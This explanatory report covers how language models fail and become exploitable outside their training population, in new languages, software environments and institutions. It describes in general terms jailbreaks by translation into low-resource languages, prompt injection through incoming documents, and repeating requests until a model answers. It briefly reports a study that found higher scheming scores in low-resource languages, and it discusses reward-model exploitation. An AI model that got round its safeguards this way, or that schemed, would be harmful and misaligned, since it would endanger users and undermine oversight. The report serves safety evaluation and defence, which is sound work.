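# Language models outside the population they were trained on: failures and security risks in new languages, software environments and institutions

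## Training populations, new settings and the terms used

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that generates text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Customers all over the world use these models, but the training material comes mostly from English text, widely used software, and institutions that publish their documents. The *population* is the whole set of users, texts, tasks or systems from which a sample comes. The *setting* is the language, software environment or institution in which somebody uses the model. When the setting lies outside the training population, a model can have weaknesses that its tests did not cover, and these can cause accidents or be exploited by attackers.

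Suppose a bank in the United States tests a customer-support assistant built on such a model. It tests the assistant in English, on its own customer database, and under its own rules about who may approve a refund. The tests go well, and the vendor finds three more buyers, each with a condition the tests did not cover. One wants the assistant to answer in Swahili. Another runs a records system that did not appear in the model's training. The third is a public office, where a clerk may prepare a payment but only a designated officer may approve it. Public offices are now ordinary customers. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, cite an OECD count in which 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government.

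### Where a model's behaviour comes from

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), across about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1. Most of the model's ability with Swahili grammar or database commands starts here. Much of the text comes from a public web archive run by the non-profit Common Crawl. Common Crawl describes its data, once filtered by others, as a primary source for many language models. The archive omits pages that require a login (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026), so it mostly lacks public offices' case files and the pages inside banks' software.

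The share of English on the web depends on whether one counts sites or pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* lists English as the language of 49.5% of sites as of mid-August 2026. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, report that English accounts for 42% of pages in a web archive but 18% of the world's speakers.

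The mix of languages in a model's training data seems to lean much further towards English. Developers rarely publish this mix, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it by having small pretrained models write 100,000 passages each from an empty prompt and counting how many were in each language.

| Source of text | English | Chinese | All languages outside the web's ten largest |
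|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of the web archive | 43.0% | 4.1% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 1.0% |

Takase and Honda checked the method on Llama 2, whose developer disclosed its mix, and found rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 (1 would mean an identical ordering of languages). The check tests the order of the languages and is less informative about the exact percentages, but the gap between 43% and 92% is wide enough to allow for considerable error. Swahili falls within the last column. Researchers call a language with little text available for training *low-resource* and one with plenty *high-resource*, but they use different cutoffs.

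A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on example requests paired with good answers. This stage is called instruction tuning. *Pragyaan* (2025), a project that builds such examples for Indian languages, describes the large collections as still mostly English. Teams that want other languages translate English examples, fill in templates or write new examples by hand. Translation is probably the cheapest of these methods, but the translated requests still reflect what English speakers ask about.

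People or other models then compare answers and mark the better one. Nobody can rate every answer a model might give, so developers use these ratings to train a *reward model*, whose automatic scores guide further training. Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether 21 public datasets from these later stages favored American or British English by counting word forms from 1,813 matched pairs, such as spellings in -ize and -ise. American forms made up 76% of the matches in instruction data, 80% in preference data, 85% in reward-model feedback and 87% in safety-preference data. These counts don't show who wrote or rated the text.

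The raters may live far from the population whose language they rate. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya. Of these, 120 had labelled data, 33 had checked user preferences, and 51 reported having worked directly for OpenAI. The survey went out through a workers' collective, so it is weak evidence about the workforce as a whole. But it does show why a rater's country is a poor guide to the language of their ratings, since a Kenyan who scores English answers adds no Swahili ratings.

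*Safety training* uses similar methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its issue brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and that when they do, they cover a handful of high-resource ones. The assistant's refusals to the Swahili-speaking customer therefore depend largely on whether its safety training in English carries over to Swahili.

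An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Developers train agents on practice tasks inside simulated software. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes these environments as central to training at the leading laboratories. They began with maths and coding problems whose answers a program can check, and now cover a wider range of tasks. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that they imitate products such as Slack, Salesforce, Amazon's cloud terminals, Microsoft OneDrive, Gmail, Discord and Atlassian's tools. Developers are unlikely to simulate a records system that a local contractor built for one ministry.

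A *safety filter* is a separate classifier that screens what goes into or comes out of a deployed model. Developers combine filters with other safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one can catch what another misses. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth. Filters have training populations too, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that text in mixed languages can defeat filters trained largely on monolingual text. It also says it is unclear whether safety failures outside English start in the model, the filter or both. The bank's English tests could not have settled this for the assistant, because a filter that works well in English hides how the model would have answered without it, so evaluators have to test the two separately.

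### Two forms of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs, or the right answers to them, in training or testing and those in use. Write *x* for an input and *y* for the right answer. The cases that a model meets follow a joint distribution

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

where P(x) gives how often each input turns up and P(y | x) gives which answer is right for it. Either factor can change.

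In the first form, which statisticians call covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, the inputs change when customers start asking in Swahili why a card payment failed, but they should get the same explanation as customers who ask in English. In the second form, concept shift, P(y | x) changes. If an employee at the bank types an instruction to pay out a refund, the assistant should carry it out. If an employee at the public office types the same instruction, word for word, the assistant should prepare the payment and pass it to the officer.

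The two forms need different remedies. In the first, the request contains what a competent reader needs, so a model with good enough Swahili will get it right. In the second, the request looks identical in both places, so ability alone is not enough and somebody has to supply the office's rule. Once the rule is part of the input, for example in the assistant's standing instructions, the problem becomes one of the first form. The input is unfamiliar but has a single right answer, and the model may or may not handle it well.

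Real settings tend to mix the two. In the unfamiliar records system, new field names and error messages are new inputs, while a "close case" command that archives a file in one product but deletes it in another changes the right action. A new language can also mix them. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found that translating harmful requests exposed failures in several models that English tests had missed, and that replacing the names and places in the requests with local ones exposed more. The Frontier Model Forum gives a more serious example of how the right answer can change. Information about biological materials may carry little risk where the law restricts access to them, but may be of real help to an attacker in a country without such controls.

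### Attacks and how researchers count them

A *jailbreak* is an input that a user writes to get a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker is usually someone other than the user, who hides instructions in a document, web page or tool output that the model then treats as its user's. Prompt injection is the harder problem for the public office, because an agent that handles incoming letters has to process text from strangers. Screening is more likely to miss hidden instructions in a language it covers poorly.

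Studies of such attacks report different rates, which readers can easily confuse. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests in a test that get a harmful answer. The *bypass rate* is the share of requests handled safely in English that get a harmful answer in another language. Suppose a model handles 90 of 100 harmful requests safely in English. In Swahili it gives harmful answers to 35 of the 100, including 27 of those 90. The attack success rate in Swahili is 35%, and the bypass rate is 27 out of 90, or 30%.

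Even the bypass rate does not perfectly isolate the effect of language, because models usually pick their words partly at random. A few of the 27 might have failed on a second try in English too. Some researchers therefore use the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given input produces a specified bad output in a single sample.

Researchers also have to decide which answers count as harmful. When there are thousands to grade, they often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers, but the judge may be weak in the language being tested. The Frontier Model Forum describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which researchers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. In several of these languages, the LLM judges' grades differed substantially from those of human experts, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

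### Less able, less safe, exploitable

Studies of new settings often run together three outcomes that can come apart.

A model may simply be less able in a new language. Takase and Honda gave models the same school maths problems in several languages. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 95.6% of them in English and 74.4% in Swahili. Its Swahili score rose to 79.2% when the worked examples in the prompt paired Swahili questions with English solutions, so part of the gap depends on the language the model uses to work through a problem. Because the problems are harmless and no attacker is involved, the test is a clean measure of ability.

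A model is less safe in a setting if it gives harmful answers there that it would avoid elsewhere. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, mentions a model used in Hausa, a West African language, that recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A user could have received that advice by asking an ordinary question, without any attacker being involved.

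The weakness becomes exploitable when someone can trigger it on purpose and gain from it. Attackers need not belong to the population concerned. Someone who speaks only English can translate a request with a tool, so a language with few users can still matter a good deal to security. A garbled answer to a harmful request in Swahili counts as a safety failure in most tests but gives the attacker very little. For the most dangerous subjects, the Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to measure *uplift*, which is how much more the user can do with the model than without it. Improving a model's Swahili without changing its safety training could therefore make it more exploitable.

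Loss of ability and loss of safety are hard to tell apart in practice because the two often decline together. One study in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues found that models became less safe and followed instructions less reliably in low-resource languages. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) reports higher average scores in low-resource languages for scheming (roughly, covertly pursuing aims that nobody gave the model). It suggests weaker safety training as one explanation, but acknowledges that the scores may also have shifted because the translated instructions lost nuances and the model misread them. Harmless control tasks in the same languages would help to separate these explanations.

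### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theoretical work derives consequences from assumptions about training, for instance that a model can do well on average but badly on a small group. It can give a reason to expect a weakness in the bank's assistant, but it cannot establish how large that weakness is.

Experiments can establish causes if researchers vary one thing and hold the rest constant. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures how much usefulness models lose to safety training in different languages. All its models were trained on the same 60,000 instruction examples, split equally among six languages. A comparison model received 20,000 more ordinary examples and no safety data. If more of the ordinary examples had been in English, they could have caused a gap between languages that looked like an effect of safety training. This control limited the researchers to small models.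 They had to leave out Korean because of a limitation in the models they trained, although the released Qwen3-32B writes Korean normally, and other results from small models may also not hold for larger ones.

An audit examines data or systems as they are. For example, Nayeem and Rafiei counted American and British forms in public datasets and found an imbalance. Developers' private data may look different, and finding an imbalance does not show that it caused any particular failure. Auditors of a working system can estimate how often it fails on the kinds of case they sampled. For the assistant's new buyers, the most relevant kind of audit is *external validation*, which means testing a system at a site that supplied none of its training data.

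An incident report shows that a failure has happened outside the laboratory, and a good one also explains how. If the public office reported that the assistant had paid a refund without the officer's approval, that failure would no longer be hypothetical. But the report would not give the failure rate, which depends on how many refunds the assistant handled and how many wrong payments nobody noticed.

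## Why training on one population leaves weaknesses in others

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower its *loss*, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right output. Developers usually average the loss over all the training data, so each group of examples counts in proportion to its size. If R_g is the average loss on group g, and w_g is that group's share of the data, training lowers

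R = Σ w_g · R_g.

Suppose English makes up 95% of the data and Swahili 5%. One possible adjustment to the model would cut the English loss by 0.02, and another would cut the Swahili loss by 0.30, each without changing the loss on the other language. The English adjustment lowers R by 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, and the Swahili adjustment lowers it by 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. If the model has room for only one of them, training favours the English one, even though the Swahili improvement is fifteen times as large. With equal weights, the reductions would be 0.010 and 0.150, and training would favour the Swahili adjustment. A 5% share is also high for Swahili. Takase and Honda estimated that all the languages outside the web's ten largest together made up 1.7% of Llama 3.1's training data.

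The example depends on the two adjustments competing, but a large enough model can often make both. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained three classifiers that got at least 99.9% of their training examples right even in the worst group. On new examples, the classifier that told water birds from land birds was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 60.0% of the time in its worst group. Water birds usually appeared against water in the training photographs, and only 56 of the 4,795 photographs showed them against land. The classifier could memorise those 56 but not learn much from them. So a bigger model may end the competition between groups and still do badly on a small one. Competition probably matters more in pretraining, where no model fits trillions of tokens perfectly, and the shortage of examples matters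 more in later stages of training.

### A limit on the error in a new population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how bad things can get when a classifier moves from an old population S to a new one T. Their result covers yes-or-no decisions, such as a safety filter's decision to mark a request as harmful. For a classifier h,

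error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The error in S is what the bank measures with its English tests.

The distance d(S, T) compares the inputs. Any two classifiers that the training method could have produced disagree at some rate on inputs from S and at some rate on inputs from T. The distance is twice the largest gap between these two rates across all such pairs. It is large if two classifiers agree on nearly every English request but disagree on many Swahili ones. In that case, a developer cannot use English data to tell which of them to trust in Swahili. A developer can estimate the distance from unlabelled requests, and the full theorem adds a term for the sampling error in that estimate.

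The last term, λ, is the total error (error in S plus error in T) of h*, the available classifier for which that total is lowest. The proof compares h with h*. The error rate of h in T is at most the error rate of h* in T plus the rate at which the two disagree there. Their disagreement rate in T exceeds their rate in S by at most ½ d(S, T), and their rate in S is at most the sum of their error rates in S. Adding these up gives the bound.

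If a filter errs on 2% of English requests, half the distance is 0.10 and λ is 0.03, then its error rate in Swahili is at most 15%. The true rate could be far lower, so a high bound does not show that the filter will fail. Calculating λ also requires correct answers from the new population. The distance tends to grow as the classifiers become more flexible, because it gets easier to find two that agree on all the old inputs and disagree on all the new ones. For a large neural network the distance is probably close to its maximum of 2, which puts the limit at 100% or more and makes it useless.

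The bound is more useful as a list of what can go wrong. λ is large for the public office's refunds unless the input includes the office's rule, because the same instruction calls for a different response there than at the bank. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that when λ is large, we cannot expect training on the old population alone to work.

They also ask how much weight to give a small labelled sample from the new population. The new sample gets weight α and the old data gets 1 − α. As α rises, the difference between the populations matters less, but the result depends more on a few examples. The best α depends on the distance between the populations and the size of both samples, and it need not match the new sample's share of the data. A few hundred Swahili examples may therefore need far more weight than the average in R would give them.

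### Equal test scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training population. Tests on that population cannot be used to choose between these models, even if they behave very differently elsewhere. Misleading training data are a separate problem because they should give every model trained on them the same defect, whereas defects due to underspecification can change with the *random seed*, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the model's starting values and the order of the data.

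In one study, researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values of the last training stage. The models' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The comparison used only 287 images from the new camera, but chance would not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). The researchers also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. But they differed much more in how closely their gender associations for jobs matched the share of women in those jobs in the United States, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7.

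A newer experiment shows that scores on familiar data can be a very poor guide to performance on other data. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-transcribing language model six times on the same 460 hours of audiobooks, changing only the random seed. The six models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The model with the best audiobook score did worst on Common Voice. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced, but did not eliminate, the differences between seeds in how unequally the model served groups of speakers. All the speech was in English, so the result concerns new speakers and recordings rather than new languages.

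Seeds seem to matter less in pretraining. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty pretraining runs of small language models and found that training followed much the same course in all but a few. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained with different seeds came to make similar predictions for frequent tokens, but did so less reliably for rare ones. This may reconcile *PolyPythias* with the other results. Most Swahili tokens are rare in a corpus dominated by English, so two versions of the bank's assistant would probably differ more in Swahili than in English. That is an extrapolation, since the second study sorted tokens by frequency and did not compare languages.

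### Ability spreads further than safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. One is that a model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse. The other, *mismatched generalisation*, matters more for new settings. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some requests that are unlike anything in its safety training, and it answers them as it would any other request.

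On this account, the danger is highest in moderately rare languages, rather than the rarest, because the model knows them well enough to answer coherently but its refusals have not carried over to them. More pretraining brings more languages into this middle range. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that scaling models up may worsen the mismatch unless developers also broaden safety training. They call for *safety-capability parity*, meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

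Attacks they built on their two explanations succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests they tested, against models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which are now long out of date. The figure pools both explanations, so it doesn't measure how much mismatch contributes alone. The premise at least looks sound for languages, since Lemofouet and colleagues found that researchers had designed most methods and tests for safety training with high-resource languages in mind, mainly English.

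### Optimising a reward model where ratings are few

A reward model is a *proxy*, or stand-in, for the judgement of the people whose ratings it learned from. Its score for an answer can be treated as the answer's true quality plus an error. If a model produces ten equally good answers to a Swahili question, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring answer will have an error of about 1.5 on average. With 1,000 answers, that average rises to about 3.2, so the score goes up without any gain in quality. If the reward model most overrates bad answers, such as fluent Swahili with the wrong facts, choosing from more answers makes the result worse. Fewer ratings mean larger errors, so the damage is probably greatest in languages that few raters covered.

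*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect with a "gold" reward model standing in for human raters and weaker models trained to imitate it. As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the result depends on the amount of rating data. In their simplified setting, the average gain in true quality is at most

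σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is how far optimisation may move the model's outputs from where they started, M is the number of comparisons between pairs of answers, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given request. The term in M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the ratings give no information about answers that were not compared. The best of n draws from a normal distribution beats the average by at most about σ√(2 log n).

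The formula can be applied to languages, though the paper does not do so. Suppose pM is 1,000,000 for English requests and 1,000 for Swahili ones. The logarithm in the formula is then about 14.5 for English and 7.6 for Swahili, and the maximum gain from optimisation in Swahili is 72% of that in English, a mild reduction for having a thousandth of the data. But if developers set K at 14 for the whole model to suit English, the Swahili ratings cannot support any gain from optimisation beyond about 7.6, and any further optimisation can only exploit the reward model's errors.

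In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. But Aouad and colleagues also used a reward model instead of human raters and did not compare languages.

If the new population wants different answers, λ in the bound is large, and more ratings from the same people would not help. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) points out that preferences vary with region, language and culture and change over time, while developers train on a fixed set of ratings.

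### Why skills and refusals may transfer anyway

All these arguments are weaker if a model uses the same internal computations for several languages. The example at the start assumed that the English adjustment did nothing for Swahili, but if it also improved Swahili, Swahili speakers would benefit from the 95% as well. If a model represents the English and Swahili versions of a request in nearly the same way, the bound's distance between the two populations, measured on those representations, is small. Both versions have the same right answer, so λ can be small as well, and good English performance should carry over to Swahili.

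There is decent evidence of such sharing. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that models reuse grammar mechanisms across languages, especially languages with similar structure. The amount of training data had little effect on this reuse, which should help small languages that resemble large ones. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) trained hate-speech detectors in 14 languages and tested each one in all 14. Detectors trained on Arabic or Indonesian did better on Persian than the detector trained on Persian. Other pairs transferred poorly, and the detector trained on Chinese scored only 38 on Arabic. Training data in the user's own language are therefore sometimes unnecessary, but a developer can only know this for a given pair of languages by testing it.

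*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain et al., 2025) makes the strongest case that models lack less knowledge than the gaps between languages suggest. The study asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about facts that appear on Wikipedia in only one language. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, correctly dated an organisation called Kreeda Bharti to 1992 when asked in Hindi, but often got the year wrong in Hebrew. The wrong answers scattered around the right year, whereas they should have been unrelated guesses if the knowledge had been missing in Hebrew. When the researchers combined ten answers per question, the results in the two languages agreed on about 90% of the questions, and on about 95% in a second, multiple-choice test. The models mostly had the knowledge in both languages but were less confident in one.

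This result is more reassuring about knowledge than about safety. The study did not test refusals, but if they follow the same pattern, a model would usually refuse harmful requests in the weaker language and occasionally answer them. An attacker could then repeat a request until the model answered.

A model's ability to refuse harmful requests transfers to some languages. Researchers can find a *refusal direction*, a pattern in a model's internal activity that they can strengthen or weaken to make it refuse more or less. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reported that a direction taken from one language works almost perfectly in others where the model already refuses well. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, notes that the only truly low-resource language in that work was Yoruba, where transfer was limited.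 She added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the procedure on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Directions from languages with good or partial refusals transferred broadly, but those from languages where the model's refusals were weakest did not reliably control refusal in any language, including other languages with weak refusals. The evidence for a universal mechanism is therefore weakest for the languages that most need better refusals. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models can distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally and still fail to refuse.

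Comparing finished models does not easily show how much a model learned about one language from another. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) tested this directly by giving language models text in a second language that fitted two grammatical rules equally well, and varying how much evidence for one of the rules the first language contained. The second-language text left the right rule underspecified, and only the first language could supply the missing evidence. The first language moved the models only slightly towards the right rule, and the effect depended on the pair of languages and how much vocabulary they shared.

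Transfer is also improving. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, compared twenty models using a measure that separates transfer from general gains in accuracy. They found clear progress over time, but larger size helped less than they had expected. A gap in an old model is therefore weak evidence of a gap in a new one, and greater size alone may not close it.

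### Training for the worst-off group

If the weights are the problem, developers can change them. Sagawa and colleagues trained models to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

minimise over models: max over g of R_g.

*CTC-DRO* (2025) applies the idea to differences between languages in speech recognition, using the same weighted sum as before but choosing the weights to maximize the total. In practice, the algorithm alternates between raising the weights of groups with high losses and updating the model. If Swahili has the higher loss in the opening example, the model now gets the adjustment that favors Swahili.

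The table gives the percentage of new examples that Sagawa and colleagues' classifiers got right. Worst-group training here includes stopping before the model fits its training data perfectly.

| Task | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Worst-group training, average | Worst-group training, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
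| Hair colour in portraits | 94.8 | 41.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 82.5 | 65.7 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Worst-group training raised accuracy on the worst groups by between 12 and 47 points and lowered average accuracy by one to four. These gains required stopping early or otherwise limiting how closely the model fitted the training data. When the researchers trained the hair-colour model to completion, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training, because a model that already gets every training example right has no worst group to improve.

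The method also needs a group label on every training example. Text is easy to label by language but much harder to label by the kind of institution it suits. The protection covers only the listed groups and mixtures of them, so it doesn't extend to a ministry's records system that appears nowhere in the training data. And a group can have a high loss because its data are bad. If the Swahili examples are poor translations, the method will put more and more weight on reproducing them.

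Recent work extends the idea to preference ratings. Xu and colleagues modify direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. They train against the worst case among all sets of preferences within a chosen distance of the ones collected, and report better results than the standard method when preferences shift. *TPO* (2026) allows for changes in which answer people prefer, what they ask and how much each group counts. These methods do not need examples from the new population, but developers have to decide in advance how large a shift to prepare for. If they prepare for too small a shift, the new population may fall outside the protected range. Sagawa and colleagues warn that preparing for too large a shift can produce an overly cautious model, trained for populations that are unlikely to exist.

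## Why some failures appear only as use grows

A model can pass its tests, stay exactly as it was, and a year later fail thousands of times a day. The number of failures to expect in N queries is

F = N · Σ w_g · f_g,

where w_g is the share of queries from group g and f_g is the rate at which the model fails on them. N grows as people use the model more. The shares w_g change when new kinds of users arrive. The rates f_g rise when attackers start choosing queries that make the model fail.

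A developer can partly tell these causes apart from its logs. If only the number of queries, N, has grown, failures per query stay the same. If the mix of users has changed, failures per query rise overall but not within any one language. A rise within a single language suggests attackers, although ordinary users may also have started asking for different things.

### More queries from the same population

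Suppose a language makes up 0.5% of the prompts in a test, and the model fails on 5% of the prompts in that language and on no others. The chance that any one test prompt reveals the failure is 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or one in 4,000. The probability that a test of 2,000 prompts reveals no failures is (1 − 0.00025)^2000 ≈ 0.61. If people send the model ten million comparable queries a day, 50,000 of them are in the language and about 2,500 fail. Ordinary queries may not be comparable to test prompts, however. Safety tests consist largely of harmful requests, which are much rarer in ordinary use, so ten million ordinary queries would produce fewer safety failures.

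A test with no failures puts only an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures on n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This chance drops to 5% when pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 2,000 prompts the limit is 0.15%, which still allows up to 15,000 failures in ten million queries.

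The limit for the language alone is much higher, because only about ten of the 2,000 prompts were in it. Even if all ten answers are clean, the failure rate could be as high as 26% (3/n gives 30%, but the approximation is rough for such a small n). To show that the model fails on less than 0.1% of prompts in the language, a developer needs about 3,000 clean answers in it. If only 0.5% of the test prompts were in the language, the test would need 600,000 prompts to include that many. Writing 3,000 prompts in the language and reporting the result separately takes much less work.

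Very large tests have the same limit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays old ChatGPT conversations with a new model before releasing it. The paper points out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

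Repeating the same query also counts as more use, since the answer can differ each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. They first generated one answer per request by always taking the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers per request. The table gives the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

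| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures in the right-hand column are probably somewhat too high. An LLM judge graded the answers, and if it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, that error alone would put about 63% of requests in that column. Still, a test with one answer per request clearly misses many failures.

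### Forecasting the worst queries from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that a test did not contain. They begin with each test query's elicitation probability p and convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can take any value, so every extrapolated score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

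Let S(ψ) be the share of queries whose score exceeds ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line among the highest scores:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

−log n = a·Q(n) + b,

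Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Their paper has log n − b in the last step, which looks like a misprint. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, who build on the method, give the plus sign. Converting the score back into a probability gives

−log p = e^(−Q(n)) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

Because a is negative, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, p is 0.0001 for the top-1% query and 0.001 for the top-0.1% query. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, and the forecast is that it will keep falling by a quarter for every tenfold increase in queries.

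| Number of queries, n | −ln p | p of the query that one in n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 0.05 |

At 100,000 queries, the developer should expect one that gets a bad answer about once in 50 tries, although hardly any test query did so more than once in 1,000. (With the minus sign, the formula would put the top-1% query at 0.97 instead of 0.0001.)

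The same line yields forecasts of three quantities:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest p among the n queries in deployment.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries with p above some threshold. In the example, about one query in 100,000 has p above 0.02.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once, 1 − Π(1 − p_i).

The overall risk can be high even when no single query looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 independent queries has a 0.00001 probability of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

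To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. Most of the forecasts were for Anthropic models from 2024. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries, not just the ten highest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

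| Forecast quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but a few bad misses account for much of it. The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and the worst-query forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

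Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without sampling any answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled answers and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts in that test were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. None of the tests reached the scale of a real deployment, because the forecasts extended to at most about a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had tested.

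Sampling enough answers to estimate a small p takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with *importance sampling*. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the copy. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around 0.0001, for which the same number of ordinary samples would usually include no harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's parameters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate individual probabilities and suggests using the results as inputs to the forecast by Jones and colleagues.

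### When the mix of users changes

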